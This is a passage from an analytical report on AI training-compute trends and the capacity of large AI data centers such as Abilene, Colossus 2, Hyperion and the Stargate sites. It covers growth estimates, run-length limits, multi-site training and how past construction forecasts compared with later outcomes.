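| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest models | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

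The estimate of slower growth for the large-scale group was based on only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slowdown might be noise. Later data support that warning. In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year, after finding similar rates for notable models, frontier models, language models and the top models of leading companies. The 4.2 in the table has a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI's database of notable models shows growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010.

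A comparison of AlexNet with Grok 4 gives a similar answer. Grok 4 took about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, 12.8 years later:

(10⁹)^(1/12.8) ≈ 5.0

### The latest estimate

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for language models that ranked among the five largest had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. An undated Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The data behind this estimate probably end in 2025. Epoch AI also says that training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at a factor of 5 a year.

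The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 5 times a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early December 2026. Developers may have trained models of that size, but none has published the figures needed to confirm it.

Precise estimates of training compute were already scarce in mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Only nine had high-precision estimates, and eight had no numerical estimate. Of the 12 listed models released or announced in 2025, three had high-precision estimates (Grok 3, Llama 4 Behemoth and Huawei's Pangu Ultra) and five had no numerical estimate.

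Epoch AI inferred many of the other figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But Epoch AI later used $200 million as a rough cost for GPT-4.5's main training stage, compared with about $500 million for Grok 4. If both models cost the same per operation, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the listed figure. An error of that size equals eight months of growth at 5 times a year.

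### What Abilene could train

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the utilization and the training time. At Abilene, the first two multiply to 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, the combined 8-bit speed of about 1,019,000 H100e. Assume that OpenAI used the whole campus for one run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilization:

2.02 × 10²¹ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

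That is about ten times the estimate for Grok 4 and close to what the trend implies for December 2026. The same assumptions give 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Colossus 2.

The 100 days and 30% are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each of them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. At Abilene that range gives 2.6 to 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, the paper assumes only 5% to 20%, and its appendix uses 1% to 10%. The model spends much of that stage producing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. A 100-day run of reinforcement learning alone at Abilene, at 5% utilization, would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the training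 compute of Grok 4.

Utilization and peak speed also have to refer to the same number format. Abilene's 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second is for 8-bit numbers. A run that used 16-bit numbers at 30% of the chips' 16-bit speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations, half as many as an 8-bit run at 30% of the 8-bit speed. Denain and Wu use the 16-bit speed for every model in their sample except MiniMax-M2, the only one whose developer reported 8-bit training.

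### How training compute can grow faster than the largest site

Over three years, growth of 4.4 times a year multiplies training compute by 85, while growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the record site's capacity by 36:

(4.4 / 3.3)³ ≈ 2.4

If training compute instead grows fivefold each year, it increases by a factor of 3.5 relative to the record site. The developer has to make up the difference by using its chips for longer, using them more efficiently, or adding chips from elsewhere.

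Longer runs can explain the whole gap so far. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models. Dividing this out of the growth in training compute leaves the growth in the computing speed that the runs needed:

5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6

4.4 / 1.4 ≈ 3.1

The record site's growth of 3.3 times a year lies between the two. Pilz and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2019 to 2025. They estimated the computing speed each training run required by dividing the model's training compute by its training time and an assumed utilization of 40%. The speed required by the largest runs grew 3.4 times a year, and the speed of the largest company-owned supercomputers grew 3.0 times a year. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

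Developers can't keep lengthening their runs indefinitely, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, which together make a dollar of compute about 4.05 times as useful. For a run of L years that has to finish on a fixed date, the benefit is then proportional to:

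L × 4.05^(−L)

The first factor is the time spent training. The second is the penalty for committing to chips and algorithms L years before the finish. The product is highest when

L = 1 / ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the best length for a training run would fall to 5.7 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

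Once run lengths stop growing, training compute can keep growing 5-fold a year only if developers increase computing speed faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. More recent rates suggest a share of about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4 out of 5 each year (ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.21). Without that contribution, and with computing speed growing at the same rate as before, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months.

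Each switch to a shorter number format gives a one-time gain in speed. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the peak speed of most recent chips, which would multiply annual growth by 1.26 if the industry made the change over three years. Capacity in H100e is already based on 8-bit speed, so the change lets a run use more of a site's listed capacity without adding to it. The B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but the lower precision makes it harder to train a model accurately.

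Utilization can't exceed 100%, and researchers' assumptions about it have changed little since 2018, when OpenAI assumed 33%. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%. Epoch AI left utilization out when it divided the growth in training compute among its causes, because the trend was small and data were available for few models. More reinforcement learning could even lower average utilization.

Developers also lose some time to hardware failures. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 had a goodput of 93%, meaning that training made 93% of the progress it would have made without failures and recovery. Gemini 1.0, a smaller training run, had a goodput of 97%. Eliminating every interruption would have sped up Gemini 2.5's training by only about 8%.

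A developer can also use a larger share of the site. Grok 4 used roughly 100,000 H100e, half the capacity of Colossus 1 at the time, so using the whole site would at most have doubled its training compute. The Abilene calculation above already assumes that every chip is used. Extending the run to 8.6 months and raising utilization to 40% would increase the result from 5 × 10²⁷ to 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would pass even that figure in October 2027.

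### Why the largest sites exceed any known run

According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company-owned supercomputers between 2019 and 2025 were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. Grok 4 was an exception because it used half of the site where it trained. Since then, the largest site has grown about sevenfold, while the largest known run has stayed the same.

One reason is that developers found a way to improve their models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using more compute for each new model. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimates that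 a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

Its illustration starts with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training would achieve the same result, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, training data and time while competitors were catching up. It probably chose instead to apply as much post-training as it could to a smaller model.

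OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training compute of either model, so this account is an inference. Its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a developer's final training runs can evidently shrink while its total compute use grows.

Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and further growth would substantially raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't yet check this prediction against a disclosed figure.

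A very large run also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. OpenAI would probably have had to commit about half its chips for three months, which he says "would be pretty irresponsible".

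Final training runs get only a small share of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. Their share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

But even a small share of a large fleet can provide more compute than Grok 4's training used. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute for R&D. If 9.6% of that half went to final training runs, those runs used the equivalent of about 84,000 H100e for a full year. At 30% utilization, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, three times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI would have divided them among several models, but one of those models could easily have used more training compute than Grok 4.

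Secrecy probably accounts for part of the gap between sites and known runs. Even developers that describe their training hardware often leave out the numbers needed for an estimate. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) names the type of chip and puts each pod, or group of chips, at 8,960 chips, but it gives the number of pods only as "multiple", so the total number of chips can't be calculated. Public evidence can't show how much of the gap comes from secrecy and how much from developers choosing smaller runs.

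### One site, several clusters, and one run at several sites

Adding up the chips at a site doesn't show how many of them can work together. During training, chips have to exchange results constantly, and Epoch AI's definition of a site doesn't require a network between its buildings. The owner may also divide the site among customers, as SpaceX does at Colossus 2.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models across several buildings, each containing several zones with their own fast networks. Links between buildings can carry only about a third to an eighth of the data that the chips could send at full speed. Messages between buildings also take longer to arrive, with the slowest 1% taking at least 85 microseconds, compared with 40 within a building.

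Meta deals with this by giving each part of the network the work it can handle. The chips in one zone share the calculations for a single layer of the model, which takes the most communication, and different zones hold different layers. Each building processes different batches of training data, and the buildings then combine their updates to the model, an approach called data parallelism. They can exchange updates for one layer while the chips are still calculating the next, so much of the delay doesn't slow training. Only 11.3% of the traffic has to cross between buildings.

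Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, and Li and colleagues report that training for Llama 4 reached more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings. But the number of chips alone isn't enough to estimate a run's total compute. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would need only about 15 days to perform the estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training Llama 4 Behemoth.

Google has trained across separate data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes combining groups of chips in multiple data centers to train Gemini Ultra, with data parallelism between the groups. Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, whose training run had 93% goodput. Goodput doesn't account for the time chips spend waiting for data during normal operation, so it doesn't measure how much speed Google lost by spreading the run out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says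 GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were also trained in more than one data center, but notes that the distances between the data centers aren't public.

Training across sites is harder when they are farther apart. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of GPUs, more than the electricity supply at one location can support, so Meta will have to connect separate regions. These can be more than 200 kilometres apart, with delays of 100 microseconds to several milliseconds, and the links between them may carry an eighth of full traffic or less. In their experiments and simulations, rearranging the work made training up to 65% faster than with Meta's existing arrangement. The utilization of a run across several sites therefore depends heavily on its software.

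Another approach is to communicate less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method in which separate groups of chips train mostly on their own and exchange updates without waiting for one another. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained with it scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, and conventionally trained models scored 64.4%.

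That experiment shows that training over long distances works for a fairly small model. No developer has publicly demonstrated the method at frontier scale, where small losses in quality would matter more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a 10 GW run using conventional data parallelism would be technically feasible across 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

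If a developer can link its sites, its training runs are limited by the total capacity it can connect and is willing to take away from other work, rather than strictly by the size of its largest site. Otherwise, the limit may be a single building or zone, with well below the capacity of the whole site.

### Will the largest run need 2.5 million H100e?

When Epoch AI opened its data center hub on 4 November 2025, it forecast that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if training runs kept growing at the current rate.

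Epoch AI didn't explain the calculation, but Grok 4's 100,000 H100e and growth of 5 times a year give exactly this number:

100,000 × 5² = 2.5 million H100e

If that is how Epoch AI got the figure, it is probably too high as a reading of the trend. Training compute grows 5 times a year partly because runs get longer, and a longer run needs fewer chips for the same number of operations. With runs lengthening 1.4 times a year, the number of H100e would grow only 3.6 times a year:

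100,000 × 3.57² ≈ 1.3 million H100e

The starting date, by contrast, raises the estimate to about 1.9 million H100e. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the trend will have had 2.3 years to run by November 2027. The 2.5 million figure would be reasonable if training runs soon stopped getting longer, which Epoch AI expects to happen around 2027.

Growth of 5 times a year would have brought the largest run to 500,000 H100e in November 2026, one year into the forecast. Each of the five largest sites has more than that, and Colossus 2 has more than the 1.3 million H100e that the lower calculation gives for 2027. But no developer has disclosed a run on even 500,000 H100e, so the evidence so far supports only the claim that such a run is possible.

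A single site may not reach 2.5 million H100e until shortly after the date. Epoch AI currently projects that QTS Cedar Rapids will have 2.25 million in mid-November 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer that can train across sites wouldn't have to wait for either. If OpenAI's capacity more than triples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, the company will end the year with over 5 million H100e, and a run on 2.5 million would use less than half of them.

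At 30% utilization, 2.5 million H100e would perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 26 times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI may well have enough chips for such a training run a year before the forecast date, but for more than three months it would have to give up nearly half its capacity for inference and experiments.

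## Projecting from announced projects, and how past projections did

To project a site's capacity, researchers need a completion date and a guess about which chips the owner will install, as well as the usual images and permits. Epoch AI projects only sites where construction has started, which in practice limits its projections to the next two or three years. Construction has not yet started on most of the capacity that will open in 2030.

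Projected totals for later years are too low because they leave out projects that haven't started construction. Projections for the coming year tend to be too high because construction runs late more often than early.

### Dating unfinished buildings and choosing their chips

Amazon plans 14 more buildings at New Carlisle, numbered 19 to 32. By May 2026, several foundations and a substation were visible at their site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* finds that the first 16 buildings took 22 months to get from a similar state to operation, and so expects the new ones in March 2028. An air permit gives their power, and Epoch AI assumes that Amazon will fill them with its Trainium3 chips. The expected gain is:

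1,925 MW − 1,037 MW = 888 MW

1,746,000 − 818,000 = 928,000 H100e

For most sites, Epoch AI uses margins of error of a factor of 1.5 in capacity and six months in date. These margins would put the finished site at 1.2 to 2.6 million H100e, with completion between September 2027 and September 2028. The real range should be wider, especially on the late side, because Epoch AI considers projections less certain than past estimates and delays more likely than early finishes.

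The choice of chip can matter more than the date. At the Cedar Rapids site in Iowa, which the developer QTS is building, Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* expects 510,000 H100e on 448 MW of IT power in the first phase and another 1,741,000 on 685 MW in the second. The first figure matches the 202,000 B300 chips in the projection, and the second matches the 197,000 Rubin chips:

510,000 / 448 ≈ 1,140 H100e per MW

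1,741,000 / 685 ≈ 2,540 H100e per MW

If the second phase opened with B300s instead, the finished site would have about 1.3 million H100e, not 2.25 million. The second phase also has no visible source of power. A QTS shell company has requested 616 MW from the grid, which is enough for the first phase, but the full site would need more than twice that.

### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that sites above 1 GW take one to three years to build, probably closer to one because developers can work on several buildings at once. Colossus 2 took 16 months from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, New Carlisle took 25, and Abilene took 29, if its last two buildings are running. The first capacity came after 8 months at Colossus 2 and 16 at each of the other two.

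Microsoft was slower. The first building at Fairwater Wisconsin opened 33 months after land clearing began, and the first two at Fairwater Atlanta took 30 months.

Meta tried to save time at Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, by putting chips in weatherproof tents. According to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, Meta's first five buildings there took two to three years, and it expected to finish five tents within one year. The tents went up quickly but had to wait for electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* says five looked structurally complete in May 2026 while work continued on the gas plant beside them. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat from the roof vents of only four of the six tents the plant supplies.

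### The forecasts of November 2025

When it opened its data center hub, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with the sites' later timelines. It converts IT power to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene and 1.2 for the others.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later timeline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
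| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | About 0.76 GW when complete | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (unconfirmed) | 4 months |

All five forecasts were too early. The three sites that reached 1 GW took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as Epoch AI had expected, counting from the day it published the forecasts. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also uses satellite images to date New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March 2026.

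The projection for Fairwater Atlanta got the site's size wrong. Epoch AI had called the site a borderline case and now estimates that its four buildings have 636 MW of IT power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown.

Part of the error at Prometheus came from counting buildings that were not part of the AI project. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that five of the buildings were ordinary Meta data centers and that one tent did not belong to the project either. Removing all six cut the projected total from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e. The length of the delay also depends on the cooling overhead. At a peak PUE of 1.4, Prometheus would reach 1 GW in January 2027, eight months late.

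Epoch AI did better on the size of Colossus 2. It forecast that the site would be the most powerful of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and now lists it at 1,475,000. Before the late-November revision, the forecast looked 26% too high, but the 550,000 GPUs that Musk reported in September would equal 1.39 million H100e. A forecast for a whole year is easier to get right than one for a particular month.

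Epoch AI's forecast that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027 was probably too low. If AI data centers worldwide have 44 GW and the American share is 72%, as it is for chips, the United States already has about 32 GW, though uncertainty in coverage means the figure could be anywhere from 19 to 49 GW. The total can exceed forecasts even when individual sites run late, because it includes many projects that no one had listed.

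### The projections of June 2026

Seven months later, Epoch AI had better images and many more sites. The table compares its projections from 11 June 2026 with later estimates.

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 H100e by 14 June | 769,000 on 14 June |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.11 million on 15 June |
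| Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 on 30 November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million on 1 November |
| Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by 15 November | 0 in late October, 510,000 by 31 December |

The first three projections were for dates less than a month away, and New Carlisle was still four months late. The other three, for Prometheus, Abilene and Cedar Rapids, are a better test. Epoch AI expected these sites to have a combined 3 million H100e by mid-November. According to its own later figures, they had 1.8 million at the end of that month, 60% of the projected total.

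Prometheus missed its projection mainly because Epoch AI's June estimate of the site's existing capacity, 760,000 H100e, was too high. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 419,000 H100e in May and expects it to reach 989,000 in July 2027. Meta was also more optimistic. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports a target of 1 GW by the end of 2026 and more than 500 MW already installed, though the installed figure may include tents that had no power yet.

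The developer may still finish the first phase at Cedar Rapids on its own schedule. A QTS spokesperson said in 2025 that it would finish in late 2026. On 23 October, the first three buildings looked complete, with all their chillers in place, but the many vehicles beside them suggested that workers were still bringing the equipment into service. The phase's projected capacity nearly halved between June and November, mostly because Epoch AI changed its assumption about the chips.

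Some of the later estimates are projections whose dates have passed. At the start of October, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 770,000 H100e on 30 November, based on documents that gave dates such as "late 2026" for its gas plants. The hub listed that capacity as current on that date. This is probably why Prometheus suddenly entered the top five, and it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had seen the remaining tents running. The last steps at Abilene and New Carlisle are also extrapolated, so the true results could be worse than the table suggests.

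### Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to reach 5 million H100e each. It expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027. Hyperion's first phase was due to open in January 2028, and the site had no clear completion date.

Fairwater's first building was due in March 2026. Epoch AI counts it as operational from 16 April, when Microsoft posted that the site was going live. But Oladimeji (2026) notes that the post left the building's full status unclear, and that Microsoft did not confirm it was operational until 23 June. The delay was between one and three months.

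The rest of the site has changed more. Microsoft paused the second phase in January 2025, and by May 2026 its contractors were regrading the land for a new design with nine buildings. Epoch AI assumes an average construction time of two years from then, which moves completion to May 2028, eight months later than first forecast. The projected total is now 4.53 million H100e, 80% of it in the nine buildings. If they took as long as the first building did, they would open in early 2029.

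Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still expects Hyperion's first phase in January 2028, based on a Meta blog post. It now puts that phase at 4.14 million H100e on 1,632 MW of IT power, up from 3.7 million H100e in its June estimate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had expected Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW only in late 2029 or 2030, so the expected date is now earlier. By April 2026, two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling equipment.

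Meta wants to expand Hyperion well beyond that phase. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives the expanded campus 5 GW of IT capacity, and The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the projected cost at over $200 billion. The sums are plausible for a site of that size. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per GW of IT power, 5 GW would cost $190 billion including chips, or $60 billion for the buildings and utilities alone. But Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of 5 GW at this location, where the load requested from the grid is 1.8 GW.

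### Stargate's nine gigawatts

Stargate is a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026, Epoch AI found activity at all seven of its American sites and added up their planned facility power:

| Site | Planned power | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Nothing running in July 2026 |
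| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First steel frame in March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land in February 2026 |

The total is a little over 9 GW. Abilene provides only about an eighth of that, even if all of it is now running. Epoch AI gave five of the other six sites the same completion date, the fourth quarter of 2028, which looks more like a shared deadline than five separate forecasts. To meet it, the partners would have to add about 8 GW in two years, when the first 1.2 GW took them two and a half.

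The dollar and power figures may not cover the same projects. At $30 billion per GW of facility power, which Epoch AI gives as typical, the seven sites would cost about $280 billion, a little over half the headline sum.

Companies also report the power of these sites inconsistently. The developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW for Shackelford, which Epoch AI takes to be IT power and converts to 2 GW. The site's computing capacity is even less certain. Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100e in April, but its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gave 3.6 million in July for the same power.

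OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. The cancellation reduced OpenAI's future capacity at Abilene but did not remove a data center from the world total, a distinction that a count of cancellations alone would miss.

In November 2026, Epoch AI still expected the New Mexico site to reach 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028, which would make it the third-largest planned site Epoch tracks.

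### SpaceX's target of 10 GW

SpaceX is aiming for 10 GW in 2027, more than three times the 3 GW it expects to have at the end of 2026. The best argument that it might get close is how fast it has built before. It finished the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and Colossus 2 has gone up faster than any other gigawatt site.

Its record on dates is worse. On 17 January 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power that month and about 335 MW of total facility power. SpaceX passed 1 GW there by mid-June and 1.5 GW between then and the end of November, both several months later than Musk had said.

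The size of the new target matters more than a delay of a few months would. Going from 3 to 10 GW in a year means adding 7 GW, and BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* estimates that the whole American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. Filled with Rubin chips, 7 GW of capacity would provide roughly 13 to 18 million H100e, about as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's hub have today, and would cost $210 to $270 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The two Colossus sites should reach only about 1.9 GW of IT power by February 2027. SpaceX will probably keep growing quickly, but it is very unlikely to reach 10 GW in 2027.

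### What holds projects up

Electricity is the best-documented cause of delay. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. Many developers have responded by building their own power plants. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of announced gas capacity at data center sites but could find a target date for only 56% of it.

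The equipment for private power plants is also scarce. Cleanview reports that the efficient turbines utilities use can take up to seven years to arrive. So Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines for Abilene, and Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for Shackelford. Private plants are expensive. An empty data center with a power connection typically costs $9 to $11 billion per GW, while Crusoe's chief executive put its cost at $19.2 billion with gas plants included.

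Cleanview argues that on-site power hasn't even saved time, since New Carlisle, using grid power, reached 1 GW before Abilene. But that is only one comparison, and New Carlisle started almost four months earlier. Colossus 2 relied on its own turbines and was faster than either. On-site power seems to help builders who can get the equipment quickly, but it adds the risk that the power plant will be late, as at Prometheus.

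Financing has so far been less of an obstacle. None of the missed dates above has a known financial cause, and Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But according to summaries on Epoch AI's data center page, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing. Meta has already financed Hyperion through a $27 billion deal that keeps the debt off its balance sheet.

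Local opposition has stopped or threatened some projects. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. In March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate site there. By June, environmental groups were also trying to persuade the federal energy regulator to slow permitting. Cleanview thinks the project could be delayed by years if they succeed, and Epoch AI's projection of 2028 allows little time for such a delay.

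Builders can get faster and still finish long after the dates they announce. SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025-2027*, an analysis by a data vendor, finds that median completion dates improved by five months in 2025 and that huge campuses no longer carry more risk of delay than midsize ones. *Where are all the data centers*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argued that nobody had built a 1 GW data center yet. Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 suggest that this is no longer true, but the newsletter is right that some companies call a site operational when only one phase is running.

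### The record site through 2028

The table lists the records that four current projections would set, next to the trend fitted to the nine records up to May 2026.

| Date | Site | Projected capacity | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.8 million H100e | 1.9 million |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids | 2.3 million | 4.4 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | 4.1 million | 5.2 million |
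| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 million | 7.9 million |

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record to stall after Colossus 2 and return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion opened. It projected 3.5 million H100e for Cedar Rapids but has since cut that figure by more than a third, so a return to the trend now depends on Hyperion, which would still be about 20% below the trend.

The trend in the table, fitted to nine records, is growth of 3.3 times a year. Adding the two later records at Colossus 2 and these four projections to the fit lowers growth to 2.9 times a year. If all four projects arrive six months late, growth falls to 2.4 times a year, a doubling time of just over nine months.

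The projected records also depend heavily on better chips. Fairwater Wisconsin would have 1.8 times as much IT power in May 2028 as Colossus 2 had in late November 2026. That is growth of only 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.3 times a year in the past. With chips like those in its first building, the finished site would have about 2.7 million H100e instead of 4.5 million.

A company could still beat these projections with a site it hasn't started. At the pace of Colossus 2, a project that breaks ground in January 2027 could reach 1 GW by May 2028, but it would need Rubin chips and about 1.8 GW of IT power to match Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that might expand or open early and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than its past trend through 2028.
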